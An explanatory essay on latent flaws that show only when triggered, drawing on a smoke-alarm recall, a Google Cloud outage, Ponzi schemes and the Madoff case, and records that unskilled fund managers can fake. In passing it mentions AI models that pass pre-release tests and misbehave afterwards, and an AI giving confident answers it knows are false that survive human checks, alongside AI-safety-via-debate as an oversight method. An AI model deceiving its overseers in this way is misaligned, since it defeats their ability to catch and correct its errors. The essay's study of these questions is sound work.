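# Flaws that can be shown only when the system fails in use

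## Flaws, triggers and what it takes to show a flaw

A latent flaw is a defect in a system that has not yet caused any wrong output or outcome. It causes a failure only when a particular condition, called the trigger, occurs. A failure is an event in which the system visibly does not do what people relied on it to do. Latent flaws occur in hardware, software and finance. For example, a Ponzi scheme pays every investor who asks until withdrawals exceed the cash it holds. AI developers worry about a similar pattern, in which a model passes its tests before release and misbehaves afterwards. Until the trigger occurs, a flawed system and a sound one can have the same clean record, meaning a history of tests or use in which nobody observed a failure.

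Smoke alarms give a plain example. In March 2018 the manufacturer Kidde recalled about 452,000 of them in the United States, because a yellow cap left on at the factory could cover one of the two smoke sensors. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) published the recall. According to CPSC's *Kidde Recalls Dual Sensor Smoke Alarms* (2018), the company had received one report of a cap, on an alarm that nobody had yet installed, and no reports of incidents or injuries. On the ceiling, a capped alarm looks like any other. It may well pass its monthly check too, since on the general advice in Kidde's *How can I tell if my smoke alarm is working?* the test button sounds the alarm if the circuitry, horn and battery work. The sensors are not on that list. (This varies by product: a manual hosted on Manuals.online describes a button that simulates smoke and heat, and so does test the sensors.)

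### Fault, error and failure

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or presumed cause of an error. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. They call the input that activates a dormant fault the activation pattern, which is close to what "trigger" means here.

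Google traced a Google Cloud outage of June 2025 to code added on 29 May to Service Control, a component that checks requests against quota policies, according to the incident report quoted in Willison (2025). Engineers released the code region by region and saw nothing wrong, because the defective part ran only after a certain kind of policy change. The triggering change came on 12 June. It contained blank fields, as Cyber Security News reported, and the code could not handle them.

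| | Capped smoke alarm | Google Cloud, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A cap over one sensor | Code that cannot handle blank policy fields |
| Trigger | A fire whose smoke the other sensor misses or picks up late | A policy change with blank fields |
| Error | The covered sensor registers clean air | A null pointer (a reference to nothing) in the running program |
| Failure | No warning, or a late one | Crashing servers and rejected customer requests |

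Errors do not always reach the output. A program may never read the corrupted part of its memory, or a spare component may make up for the broken one. "Latent flaw" is therefore a somewhat broader term than "dormant fault", because a latent flaw may already be producing errors that stay inside the system. Avizienis and colleagues warn that when a system compensates for faults automatically, the compensation can hide a gradual and eventually fatal loss of spare capacity. In the smoke alarm with two sensors, the uncovered sensor may detect a real fire in time to warn the household, in which case the fire does not reveal the cap on the other sensor.

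They also measure failure against what the system is for. A system can meet every line of its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, who may recognise this only from the consequences. Some failures are therefore open to dispute, and somebody has to judge them.

### A fact about what would happen

A flaw can exist before it has done anything. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, and the standard example is a glass that is fragile although nobody has ever struck it. On the simplest account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object has the disposition to do M under condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. The capped alarm would stay silent in a certain kind of fire. This is true even in a house with no fire, where no amount of watching the alarm will reveal the flaw.

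The simple account has well-known counterexamples, and one of them matters for testing. Suppose a dead electrical wire is attached to a device, known in the literature as a fink, that makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire with a conductor will find it live, although it was dead a moment before. Maintenance can go wrong in the same way. If a technician cleans an alarm's sensor and changes its battery before testing it, the test shows whether the alarm works now, but not much about whether it would have worked during the past year.

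The philosopher David Lewis proposed a repair in 1997, which requires the object to have some intrinsic property B such that, if C occurred and the object kept B for long enough, C and B would together cause M. If he is right, a latent flaw depends on a feature the system already has, such as a cap or a missing line of code, and people can look for that feature without waiting for C. Philosophers still dispute whether all dispositions are intrinsic in this way, but for manufactured things it seems a reasonable working assumption.

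### Triggers that come one at a time, and triggers that come all at once

A shared trigger is one that reaches all users or all copies of a system at about the same time. The blank policy fields were a shared trigger because they reached Google's systems everywhere within seconds, whereas house fires mostly strike one house at a time. Whether a trigger is shared affects how much warning anyone gets.

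Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 copies of a device have the same flaw, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of meeting its trigger in a given year. If the triggers are independent, about one copy fails per year on average, and the chance of seeing at least one failure within three years is 95%. After the first failure, the other owners can be warned and can remove the fault from their own devices. If instead a single condition triggers the flaw in every copy at once, again with a one in 1,000 chance per year, the average is still one failure per year, but the chance of seeing no failures in three years is 99.7%. When the condition does occur, all 1,000 copies fail together, so no owner is warned by an earlier failure.

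Systems can share a fault without sharing the trigger that exposes it. The faults in Kidde's capped alarms had a common origin in the factory, which makes them "related" in Avizienis and colleagues' terms, but the fires that would expose them happen separately. Google's regions shared both the fault and the trigger. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, explains that the gradual rollout did not help because the bad code depended on particular data and never ran during the rollout. One policy change then caused it to run globally. According to Cyber Security News, Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and deployed a kill switch within 40, but the data spread far faster than that.

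Dependence on a common supplier can have a similar effect. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, attributed its October 2025 outage to "a latent defect" in the automation that manages network addresses for one of its databases. The defect disrupted the database in one region, but the customers and other AWS services that depended on it there could not open new connections during the same few hours.

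### The critic, the judge and four ways to show a flaw

Often one person finds a flaw and another acts on it. The critic's job is to find a flaw and prove it to the judge. The judge, who usually has less time or skill, decides whether the critic has proved it. A flaw is demonstrable if the critic can prove it with evidence the judge can check.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in short turns before a human judge, with each winning only if the other loses. In their example, one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. The first then points out a flaw the judge had not thought of, that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second may answer that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last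 point in dispute, without considering every possible destination. The scheme assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues think needs to be established by experiment in each setting.

A critic can show a judge a flaw in four ways: wait for the failure, bring about the trigger in a test, inspect the mechanism, or argue from known facts.

Waiting for a system to fail gives very strong evidence of a flaw, but the failure has to happen first. That is tolerable for a flickering lamp. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reject this approach for AI harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, because people can't wait to see such harm in the world before deciding what to do about it. They accept that developers therefore have to prepare before they have clear evidence of the capabilities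 that would make the preparation necessary, and they call this an evidence dilemma.

A test supplies the trigger on purpose, under conditions where failure does little damage. Real smoke or a faithful imitation would trigger the flaw in the alarm, and a policy entry with blank fields would have triggered the one at Google. But someone has to think of trying blank fields. Avizienis and colleagues say that testing all possible inputs is generally impractical, and that most faults remaining in large, complex software are "elusive", activated by combinations of internal state and outside requests that are rare and hard to reproduce. The tester must also be able to tell a right output from a wrong one, which is easy when the output is the sound of a horn and much harder when it is a hundred-page report.

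Inspection needs no trigger. Owners of the recalled alarms only had to take the device down and look through an opening in its side for something yellow, as long as they knew that yellow indicated the flaw. Reading a program's source code is also inspection, but there is much more to look at, and flaws aren't marked by anything as obvious as a colour.

Arguing from known facts means drawing a conclusion about a system from its design, its production history or the fate of similar systems. Kidde's recall covered alarms with date codes from 10 September 2016 to 13 October 2017, so a code in that range on the back of an alarm was reason to suspect it before anyone looked inside. A mathematical proof about a program is the strictest form of such an argument. Engineers also argue for the opposite conclusion, as in a safety case, which Shah and colleagues define as a structured argument, supported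 by a body of evidence, that a system is safe. In practice people combine the methods. The recall used date codes to pick out the alarms worth checking, then inspection to determine whether each one had the flaw.

### Why a proof may be missing

When people say that nobody could have shown a flaw in advance, they may mean any of four quite different things.

- The flaw leaves no evidence. Nothing that anyone could observe or measure before the trigger distinguishes the flawed system from a sound one. If Lewis is right, pure cases should be rare. The likeliest candidates are flaws that lie partly outside the system, such as reliance on a supplier who will decide only on the day of the crisis whether to deliver.
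- Evidence exists, but nobody has access to it. Imagine the capped alarm in a sealed case with no side opening. More argument is no use here, as Irving and colleagues note with the example of a coin flip: two debaters cannot usefully argue heads or tails if the coin stays hidden. Someone has to open the case.
- The critic has evidence that the judge cannot check. An engineer may read the fault off a circuit trace that means nothing to the homeowner. Debate is an attempt to get round this by breaking the dispute into pieces small enough for the judge. It has its own limits, among them the obfuscated argument, which has an error somewhere in its many steps that no party can locate at reasonable cost.
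- The judge could check and does not. This is the homeowner who reads the recall notice and leaves the alarm on the ceiling. Google's outage probably belongs here as well. By the company's own account the code lacked appropriate error handling, and a missing check of that kind is something a competent reviewer can find by reading.

The remedies have little in common. A judge who lacks access needs disclosure or a right to inspect, one who cannot follow the evidence needs help or a better form of proof, and one who does not look may only need a duty to look. Calling the flaw "undemonstrable" in all three cases makes oversight sound more hopeless than it is.

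Even a judge who examines the evidence can get it wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left them wrong about two times in five. Hearing a single expert argue for one answer brought no such gain.

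### Some hard cases for the definitions

If a capped alarm hangs in a house for ten years and there is never a fire, its flaw is never triggered. The alarm still has a latent flaw, because the flaw consists in how it would have behaved in a fire, and the household went without protection it believed it had. Every device fails under some condition, so everything would count as flawed unless we limited which conditions matter. The sensible limit is what people rely on the system for, so a house alarm isn't flawed just because it would fail underwater.

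A less clear case is fragile glass that survives a blow because it is thickly packed. Some philosophers say that the glass keeps its disposition to break and the packing masks it. Others, including Sungho Choi, say that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without its packing. For engineering purposes, the answer depends on the boundary of the system. The glass alone has the weakness, but the parcel does not, so a critic who reports the weakness should name the boundary. Similarly, software that crashes on blank fields is harmless while a filter removes them, but it can crash if somebody replaces the filter.

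A system can also be failing already without anyone noticing. Shah and colleagues describe an AI system that gives confident answers which stand up to human scrutiny, although the system knows they are incorrect. Avizienis and colleagues would count this as an "unsignalled" failure, one that happens without any warning to the user. The flaw is no longer latent, because it has been triggered and wrong outputs have gone out, but there has been no visible event, so this is not a failure in the narrow sense. Such a system can keep a clean record for as long as nobody checks its answers in some other way.

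## How a Ponzi scheme pays out until the day it cannot

A Ponzi scheme is a fraud in which the promoter pays earlier investors with money from later ones and tells them that the payments come from profitable investments. It is named after Charles Ponzi, who ran one in Boston in 1919 and 1920. The account statements are false almost from the start, as soon as they report an invented profit. But investors mainly rely on the scheme to pay them when they ask, and it can do that on time for years. The latent flaw is that the promoter has less money than the statements show, and the trigger is investors asking for more than the promoter has.

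### The statements and the till

A Ponzi scheme's stated balance is the total that its statements credit to investors. Deposits and withdrawals change the stated balance and the promoter's cash by the same amount, but a credited profit raises only the stated balance, because no investment earned it. The stated balance therefore exceeds the cash by the sum of all the profits the promoter has invented, plus whatever he has spent on himself.

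Early investors receive real money. After Bernard Madoff's fund, the largest Ponzi scheme on record, collapsed in 2008, the US Government Accountability Office analysed his customers' accounts. It classed 60% of individuals' accounts and 50% of institutions' accounts as "net winners", meaning the holders had withdrawn more than they had put in. Their payments cleared like any others at the time, though a trustee later reclaimed some of the gains.

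Suppose investors deposit 100 each year. The promoter credits 10% on the balance carried over from the previous year, and investors then withdraw 10% of the credited balance. The promoter takes nothing for himself. In year one, 100 comes in and nothing goes out. In year two, the promoter credits 10 on the first 100, investors withdraw 11, and another 100 comes in. The statements now show a balance of 199, but the promoter holds only 189 in cash because the 10 in credited profit was invented.

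In symbols, the stated balance B and the till C at the end of year t are:

- B(t) = 0.99 × B(t−1) + 100, because 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99
- C(t) = C(t−1) + 100 − 0.11 × B(t−1)

If the scheme starts from nothing, B(10) = 10,000 × (1 − 0.99^10), which is about 956. By then investors have deposited 1,000 and withdrawn about 482, so the scheme holds about 518 in cash. The difference of about 438 between B(10) and the cash is invented profit.

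| End of year | Statements show | Till holds | Share of the credited balance the promoter could pay next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | all of it |
| 5 | 490 | 391 | 91% |
| 10 | 956 | 518 | 59% |
| 15 | 1,399 | 394 | 32% |
| 20 | 1,821 | 30 | 7% |

(The last column counts the next year's 100 in new deposits as available.)

An honest fund that earned 10% would have issued the same statements and made the same payments. It would also have held assets worth 956.

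In year eleven the credited balance is about 1,052. Suppose bad news leads investors to ask for 65% of that, about 684, instead of the usual 10%. The promoter has 518 in cash and 100 in new deposits, 618 in all, and is 66 short. The honest fund can pay as long as it can sell its assets in time. If it can't, it may also miss a payment, as sound banks sometimes do in a run, but it still has the assets.

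The last column of the table shows that the run needed to break the scheme shrinks over time. Through year five, the promoter can pay every investor in full if that year's deposits still come in, so the scheme would pass even the test of a mass withdrawal. By year eleven, a run on 59% of balances is enough to break it, and by year sixteen, a run on a third. An investor who withdraws a small sum to see whether the money arrives learns almost nothing at any stage before the last.

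### Failure without a run

The scheme in the example fails even if nobody panics. In year 11, ordinary withdrawals of about 105 overtake deposits of 100, and from then on the promoter's cash shrinks. The scheme fails in year 21, when investors ask for their usual 10%, about 200, and the promoter has only 130.

A Ponzi scheme can keep paying investors for some time after new money stops. If deposits ended completely after year ten and investors kept withdrawing at the ordinary rate, the remaining cash would cover five more years of payments. The cash runs out quickly when withdrawals rise, usually while deposits are also falling.

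Recruiting more investors postpones the collapse. When investors withdraw a fixed share of their balances each year, deposits must grow at least as fast as the credited return, here 10% a year, to stay above withdrawals indefinitely. Deposits of 100 in the first year would have to reach about 10,700 in the fiftieth. *From Ponzi Schemes to Benign Investment Dynamics* (Parodi, 2026) models a finite pool of possible investors, in which growth slows as the pool empties. Classical schemes collapse in this model, but the same equations can also describe products that pay what they promise, given starting capital, real market returns and suitable lock-up periods (spans during which investors may not withdraw). A Ponzi scheme is therefore unsound because it lacks income, not because of its pattern of payments.

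### How long real schemes last

Real schemes rarely last twenty years. Deason and colleagues compiled data on 376 schemes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prosecuted between 1988 and 2012, and the median duration was 3.1 years. The promoter in the worked example is also unusually restrained. The median promoter in the data kept 13.2% of the money, and many promise far more than 10% a year. Charles Ponzi offered 50% in 90 days, so a deposit rolled over for a year would grow about fivefold. The data cover only schemes that were caught, so they can't show how long the others last.

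In *A Model of Charles Ponzi*, Barlevy and Xavier (2025) ask why anyone would join a scheme that has to fail. In their model, a promoter offers savers a higher return than they can earn alone. He may be genuine, or an impostor with no better investment than theirs. An impostor's debt to earlier savers keeps growing, but each new generation has only a fixed amount to invest, so he must eventually default.

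It might seem that such a fraud could never start. Savers in the last possible round would refuse to join, because nobody comes after them to fund their payout. Savers in the round before would foresee the refusal and refuse as well, and so on back to the beginning. Barlevy and Xavier's answer is that savers don't know which kind of promoter they face, and his reputation improves the longer he keeps paying. By the final round they think he is probably genuine, and they invest. (Whether they are right to reason in this way is a question for the next section.)

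In the model, a Ponzi scheme also requires savers to be rather doubtful at first. If they trusted the promoter completely, he would receive large sums at once and do better to run off with them than to spend years repaying people. The chance that an investigation will expose him in each period must also be low. Barlevy and Xavier conclude that enforcement does more than investor education to rule out such frauds.

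They predict that schemes with lower promised returns last longer, and report that this fits the evidence. In the worked example, if the promoter credits 5% instead of 10% and nothing else changes, the scheme fails in year 32 instead of year 21. If he credits 20%, it fails in year 14. A scheme that promises less is therefore harder to catch by waiting for it to fail, and its modest returns arouse less suspicion.

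Ponzi's own scheme ended in a run that began when a newspaper published evidence of its flaw. He claimed to profit by buying international reply coupons cheaply abroad and exchanging them for postage stamps in the United States. In July 1920 the financial journalist Clarence Barron pointed out that this trade could not grow large enough to support the promised payments, but people kept investing. Ponzi's press agent then sold the *Boston Post* the information that Ponzi was insolvent, and investors who read the article came for their money.

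### The warnings about Madoff

Madoff was a prominent New York broker and a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock market who also managed money for clients. Many of them invested through "feeder funds", which collected money and passed it on to him. The financial crisis of 2008 led many clients to withdraw their money at the same time, and he ran out of cash to pay them. He confessed that December. The fraud could have been exposed without a crisis, because people had been bringing evidence to the SEC for 16 years.

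The SEC's own Inspector General investigated what had become of it. Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, counted six substantive complaints between June 1992 and December 2008:

- In 1992 the SEC heard of an unregistered company that offered "100%" safe investments, and learned that the company placed all its money through Madoff.
- Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst at a rival firm, submitted versions of the same complaint in May 2000, March 2001 and October 2005.
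- In May 2003 a hedge fund manager questioned whether Madoff was really trading options in the volume he claimed.
- In April 2004 SEC examiners came across the internal e-mails of another firm, whose employees had examined their own Madoff investment and found that his account of his options trading could not be true.
- In October 2005 an anonymous informant, who had withdrawn over $5 million, reported a suspected scheme "on a massive scale".
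- In December 2006 a "concerned citizen" alleged that Madoff had mixed a wealthy client's assets with funds he controlled, and the same source added in March 2008 that he kept two sets of records.

Some of these complaints are better evidence than others. The anonymous letters gave the SEC little to check except Madoff himself. But Markopolos, the employees in the e-mails and the hedge fund manager all made much the same argument about options, apparently independently, and anyone with market data could test it.

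Madoff said he used a "split-strike conversion" strategy, which meant buying a basket of 30 to 35 large American stocks that tracked the S&P 100 index. He would then sell call options on the index, which give the buyer the right to buy at a set price, and buy put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a set price. Selling the calls brings in money but gives up large gains, while the puts cost money but limit large losses. Between the two set prices, the portfolio should still rise and fall with the market.

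Markopolos set out the problem in notes he e-mailed to the SEC in March 2001, which are in the agency's *Requested Files* (2001). Madoff had reported 3 losing months out of 87, while the market had 26. In August 1998 the S&P 500 fell 14.58% and Madoff reported a gain of 0.30%. Puts can limit a loss of that size, but they should not turn it into a profit when the rest of the strategy loses money.

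Another, simpler objection was that the options market was too small for Madoff to have used the strategy without other traders noticing. The strategy required options that covered as much stock as the basket contained. On 2 May 2000 all the outstanding S&P 100 call options on the Chicago exchange covered stock worth about $8 billion. Markopolos estimated that Madoff was managing between $3 billion and $7 billion, and even the lower figure would have required more than a third of those calls. The employees in the 2004 e-mails considered whether Madoff traded options privately instead, and thought it inconceivable that he could find enough parties to take the other side.

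Jayanth Varma, a professor of finance, read Markopolos's later submission when it became public in 2008 and judged its theoretical argument about the strategy correct. In 2009 the researchers Carole Bernard and Phelim Boyle analysed the strategy in detail and found the reported returns implausible. They used the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above a risk-free investment divided by how much the returns vary. Madoff's was 2.47, almost seven times the market's. Their analysis came too late to warn anybody, although the returns it examined had been circulating among investors for years.

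This evidence proves, or comes close to proving, that Madoff was not earning the returns in the way he said, but it does not prove a Ponzi scheme. In 2001 Markopolos wrote that he had "no hard evidence of fraud", and he allowed that the returns might be real and come from something else, such as front-running, the illegal practice of trading ahead of one's own customers' orders. His 2005 submission, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely", though it kept front-running as a remote possibility.

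Markopolos also hoped for a reward, and the SEC staff held this against him. In the e-mail exchange *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (Lamore, Nee and Markopolos, 2005), the examiner Peter Lamore wrote that Markopolos was "on a fishing expedition" and understood Madoff's operations less well than the examiners did. Lamore admitted he had been "a bit spooked" by talk of a Ponzi scheme about to crash, but said he felt much better after reading the analysis. His colleague John Nee agreed that there was still some mystery about what Madoff did, but thought a Ponzi scheme unlikely from what they had seen.

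Most of what the examiners had seen came from Madoff. In their examination earlier that year, they had looked for front-running and found none. This should have made them more suspicious, because front-running was the main way the returns could have been real. They closed the examination without learning where the returns came from.

### What outside parties could have shown

Kotz's consultants said that the most important step in examining a possible Ponzi scheme is to confirm the trades with an independent third party. According to Kotz, the SEC never did this in three examinations and two investigations of Madoff's advisory business. Staff came close several times. They most needed information from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which keeps records of the securities that brokers hold, and the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), then the brokers' self-regulator.

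| When | What SEC staff did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Obtained DTC records from Madoff, not from DTC | Nobody confirmed that they were genuine |
| 2003 | Drafted a letter asking NASD for trading data | Staff did not send it, and said the data would take too long to review |
| 2005 | Asked Barclays, the bank that Madoff said cleared trades in London, for his trades | Barclays reported a new account with no recent activity and mentioned a British affiliate, which staff did not contact |
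| After the 2005 submission | Asked NASD whether Madoff held options on a certain date | NASD reported that he held none, and staff took no further steps |
| After the 2005 submission | Drafted a letter to his supposed trading partners in Europe | Staff decided not to send it |

For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), consultants compared the trade confirmations Madoff sent to one feeder fund, Fairfield Sentry, with the Depository Trust Company's records for 26 January 2005. The confirmations showed 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies, almost 400 times the 90,200 shares in those companies that the records showed Madoff's firm held. Most of those 90,200 shares were probably held for the firm's separate brokerage business.

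In a sample of 14 stocks over several days in March 2005, the statements of Kingate, another feeder fund, showed 2 to 12 times the total trading volume that Madoff's firm had reported to NASDAQ, for every stock on every day. On 14 March, the statements showed trades in 1,643,600 shares of the software company Oracle, while the firm had reported about 136,850.

The consultants knew about the fraud before they started, which makes any check look easier than it was. Their check also had gaps. On some days Fairfield's whole portfolio was supposedly in US Treasury bills. Foreign institutions outside the SEC's authority could have been holding these, so a comparison on one of those days might have been inconclusive. The consultants could not verify the options trading because their data were incomplete. Madoff also told examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened. Checking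 this would have required a second inquiry, though the consultants thought that market was far too thin for the volumes he claimed. They concluded that a comparison would have produced a major warning sign and that further inquiry would "likely" have led to the discovery of the scheme. This is somewhat more cautious than Kotz's statement that any of the abandoned efforts, if fully carried out, would have exposed it.

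Even so, a discrepancy of 400 to 1 leaves little room for an innocent explanation, and Madoff seems to have thought so too. According to the parts of the Inspector General's report reprinted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*, he expected a call to DTC to end the scheme, but the call never came.

The staff were reluctant partly because a question from the regulator could have started a run, a risk peculiar to this kind of flaw. In June 2005 examiners in New York wanted to visit the feeder funds, but their supervisor told them not to. One examiner believed the supervisor was worried that the funds would withdraw their money and that the SEC staff would be liable. If Madoff had been honest, a run would have seriously harmed him and his clients. But DTC and NASD had no money with him, so the staff could have asked them without alarming any investor.

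### Which kind of missing proof

A count of the shares Madoff held could have shown the flaw before his scheme collapsed, although his payments alone could not have distinguished him from an honest manager. A Ponzi scheme has a shortfall as soon as its promoter invents a profit, long before any run. In the worked example, anyone who counted the cash at the end of year ten would have found 518, against the 956 shown on the statements.

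Customers had less access than the SEC, and most could not get the evidence that shares were missing. The consultants noted that the feeder funds and their auditors had no right to see the stock-trading data the consultants used, unless a specific law gave them one. Madoff also kept custody of the assets himself, and Markopolos heard that he had refused to let an investor's accountants verify his performance.

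Investors could check the options trades on their paperwork against public price records. Markopolos (2009), in *$30 Billion Equity Derivatives Hedge Fund Fraud in New York*, passed on a second-hand report of an investor who had done this, found that none of the trades matched, and withdrew. Kotz found that many private firms had decided against investing with Madoff after basic checks, though they had no power to compel information. But an investor who walks away does nothing to protect those who stay.

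The decisive evidence against Madoff was a comparison of two share counts, which required no knowledge of options. The SEC may still have had other evidence it could not understand. Markopolos told Congress that its staff lacked the expertise to follow complex financial instruments. The reviews partly support him, since the examiners were inexperienced and did not understand how Madoff's trades were supposed to settle. An examiner who can't follow an argument about index options may reasonably hesitate over it, but that argument was only a reason to investigate.

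The Madoff case therefore belongs mainly with flaws that the judge could check but does not. The SEC had the authority to ask, had drafted some of the letters, and had received answers that should have prompted more questions. The agency reportedly received tens of thousands of complaints a year, as a congressman acknowledged in the House Committee on Financial Services' *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures* (2009), and could not pursue each of them closely. That would excuse a failure to open an inquiry, but not the omission of the same basic step from all five inquiries it did open.

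The delay was expensive. Markopolos told the same committee that he estimated the scheme's size at $3 billion to $7 billion when he first complained in 2000, $30 billion in November 2005 and $50 billion by the end. If his estimates include invented profits, investors lost less cash than these figures suggest. The inquiries may have helped the scheme grow, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors.

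Depositors and US officials did lack access in Allen Stanford's fraud, which collapsed with losses of about $8 billion. Stanford sold certificates of deposit through a bank in Antigua and told customers that the local regulator audited the investments every year. He was bribing the head of that regulator, so an American depositor who asked it would have received a false assurance. US officials had no easy way to inspect the bank's assets. Yet the SEC had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997. Its Fort Worth office reviewed his operation four times and concluded each time that the returns were highly unlikely, but he stayed in business until 2009.

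## What a record without failures proves

In Barlevy and Xavier's model of a Ponzi scheme, savers trust the promoter more the longer he keeps paying. How much more they should trust him depends on how likely an impostor was to last that long. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, gives the amount:

odds of soundness after the record = odds of soundness before it × P(clean record if sound) ÷ P(clean record if flawed)

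Suppose a sound system is certain to have a clean record, and a flawed system has a 50% chance of having one. A clean record then doubles the odds that the system is sound. If a flawed system is also certain to have a clean record, the odds don't change, however long the record is.

In the model, an investigation can expose an impostor in any period, so each payment is some evidence that the promoter is genuine. If the chance of exposure were 5% a year, 60% of impostors would last ten years. A saver who first put the chance of an impostor at 50% should lower it to 37% after ten years of payments. If there were no investigators and an impostor had enough cash for twenty years of ordinary withdrawals, the saver should still put the chance at 50% after ten years.

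The same record can be strong evidence against one flaw and no evidence against another. If a smoke alarm has sounded each month when its button was pressed, its horn very probably works, but the record is no evidence about its sensors if the button does not test them.

### Copying a skilled investor's record

Hedge funds charge high fees for skill, and many do not tell investors what assets they hold. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) asked how closely an unskilled manager could copy a skilled manager's returns. They adapted the mathematician David Gale's argument about board games, in which one player does at least as well as another by copying the other's strategy. In their version, the unskilled manager copies only the returns and does not need to know how the skilled manager gets them.

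They measure a manager's contribution in each year as a factor on top of a benchmark, such as the return on government bonds. A 10% excess return is a factor of 1.10. A manager has no skill if, whatever he does, his factor is at most 1 on average. Their theorem says that such a manager can still produce any sequence of factors x₁, x₂, …, x_T, as long as none of them is below 1, with probability at least

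1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T)

He does it by selling insurance against a rare event. In the proof, the insurance is options that each pay $1 if a stock index is below a set level on a set day, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the fund has $100 million and the mimic wants an excess return of 10%. He picks a level low enough that each option is worth one eleventh of a dollar, about 9 cents, and sells 110 million of them. The buyers pay him $10 million, so the fund now holds $110 million. If the index stays above the level, the fund keeps the money and the mimic reports a gain of 10%. If the index falls below it, the fund owes the buyers exactly $110 million and has nothing left.

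Buyers pay at least the expected payout for protection against a falling market, so the fund has at least a 10/11 (1/1.10) chance of surviving the year, and otherwise loses everything. The chance of surviving several years is the product of the yearly chances. Investors gain nothing on average, since a 10/11 chance of $110 million is worth $100 million. The options can expire within a day of the sale, and the mimic can hold the benchmark for the rest of the year.

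Foster and Young point out that a mimic in this sense may sincerely believe he can outsmart the market, and that the outcome for investors is essentially the same as if he were a fraud.

In 2001 the finance professor Andrew Lo described a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners. It sold options that pay out when the S&P 500 index falls sharply. On historical prices from 1992 to 1999, according to the economics blog Econbrowser, the fund would have turned $100 million into $2.7 billion and gained every year. The same sum in the index would have grown to $367 million. The hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer told his investors in a letter after very large losses, "We were successful for a long time." *Option Strategies*, a study of the returns from selling index options, opens with that letter.

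The theorem assumes that somebody will buy the insurance. A fund of several billion dollars might not find enough buyers, which was one of the objections to the strategy Madoff claimed to use.

### What ten good years are worth

In Foster and Young's example, a skilled manager beats the benchmark by 10% every year for ten years. An unskilled mimic can match this record with probability 1/1.10¹⁰, or about 38.6%. An investor who began with even odds that the manager was a mimic should still put the chance at about 28% after those ten years, because 0.386 / (1 + 0.386) is 0.28.

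| Clean years at 10% | Chance that a mimic lasts this long | Chance that the manager is a mimic, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | 85% |
| 10 | 39% | 28% | 78% |
| 20 | 15% | 13% | 57% |
| 30 | 6% | 5% | 34% |

These figures somewhat overstate what the record proves, because they are based on a skilled manager who never misses his target and on the lowest survival rate that the theorem allows for the mimic. Foster and Young say that a mimic may do better with options that take longer to expire.

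Smaller excess returns are easier to fake. A mimic faking 2% a year has an 82% chance of lasting ten years without failing. If a manager was initially as likely as not to be a mimic, a ten-year record without a failure lowers that probability only from 50% to 45%.

The investor's starting odds that a manager is skilled matter a great deal, and the rewards for a good record lower those odds. If ten clean years bring in large fees, people without skill have a reason to start funds. Foster and Young expect a "lemons" problem, the economist George Akerlof's term for a market in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad and the bad may drive out the good. As more unskilled managers enter, ten clean years become weaker evidence of skill.

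More frequent reporting doesn't make a manager's record harder for the mimic to match. Ten annual gains of 10% and 120 monthly gains of 0.8% both multiply the investor's money by about 2.6 relative to the benchmark, so the mimic's chance of matching either record is about 1 in 2.6. However, a common statistical test, the t-test, may treat the 120 months as 120 separate pieces of evidence. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, built an imaginary "Piggyback Fund" on the mimic's strategy and showed that the t-test gives false confidence in it.

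One test of a manager's skill uses only the compound total return. If a manager has no skill, $1 invested with him will on average end up worth at most $1, after adjusting for the market. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it ends up worth $20 or more is at most one in 20. At an adjusted return of 10% a year, reaching $20 takes more than 31 years.

A few records do pass. Foster and colleagues found that shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, had a probability of about 0.00095 of doing so well without any real advantage over the market. But they had chosen Berkshire because it had done so well. If it is the best of 500 stocks, the probability must be multiplied by 500. That gives 0.475, so the record is no longer remarkable.

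### Why changing the manager's pay does not help

A better contract might keep mimics away even if the record cannot identify them. The usual hedge fund contract pays the manager 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the gains above a benchmark. In an example with a $100 million fund and safe bonds yielding 5%, Foster and Young calculate that a mimic can expect more than $40 million in fees over ten years, while the skilled manager he copies earns more than $80 million. They then examine four reforms.

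A high-water mark allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its highest past value, so a manager who loses money has to win it back before earning another bonus. The mimic, though, holds safe bonds and reports a gain every year until the crash, so the fund reaches a new high each year.

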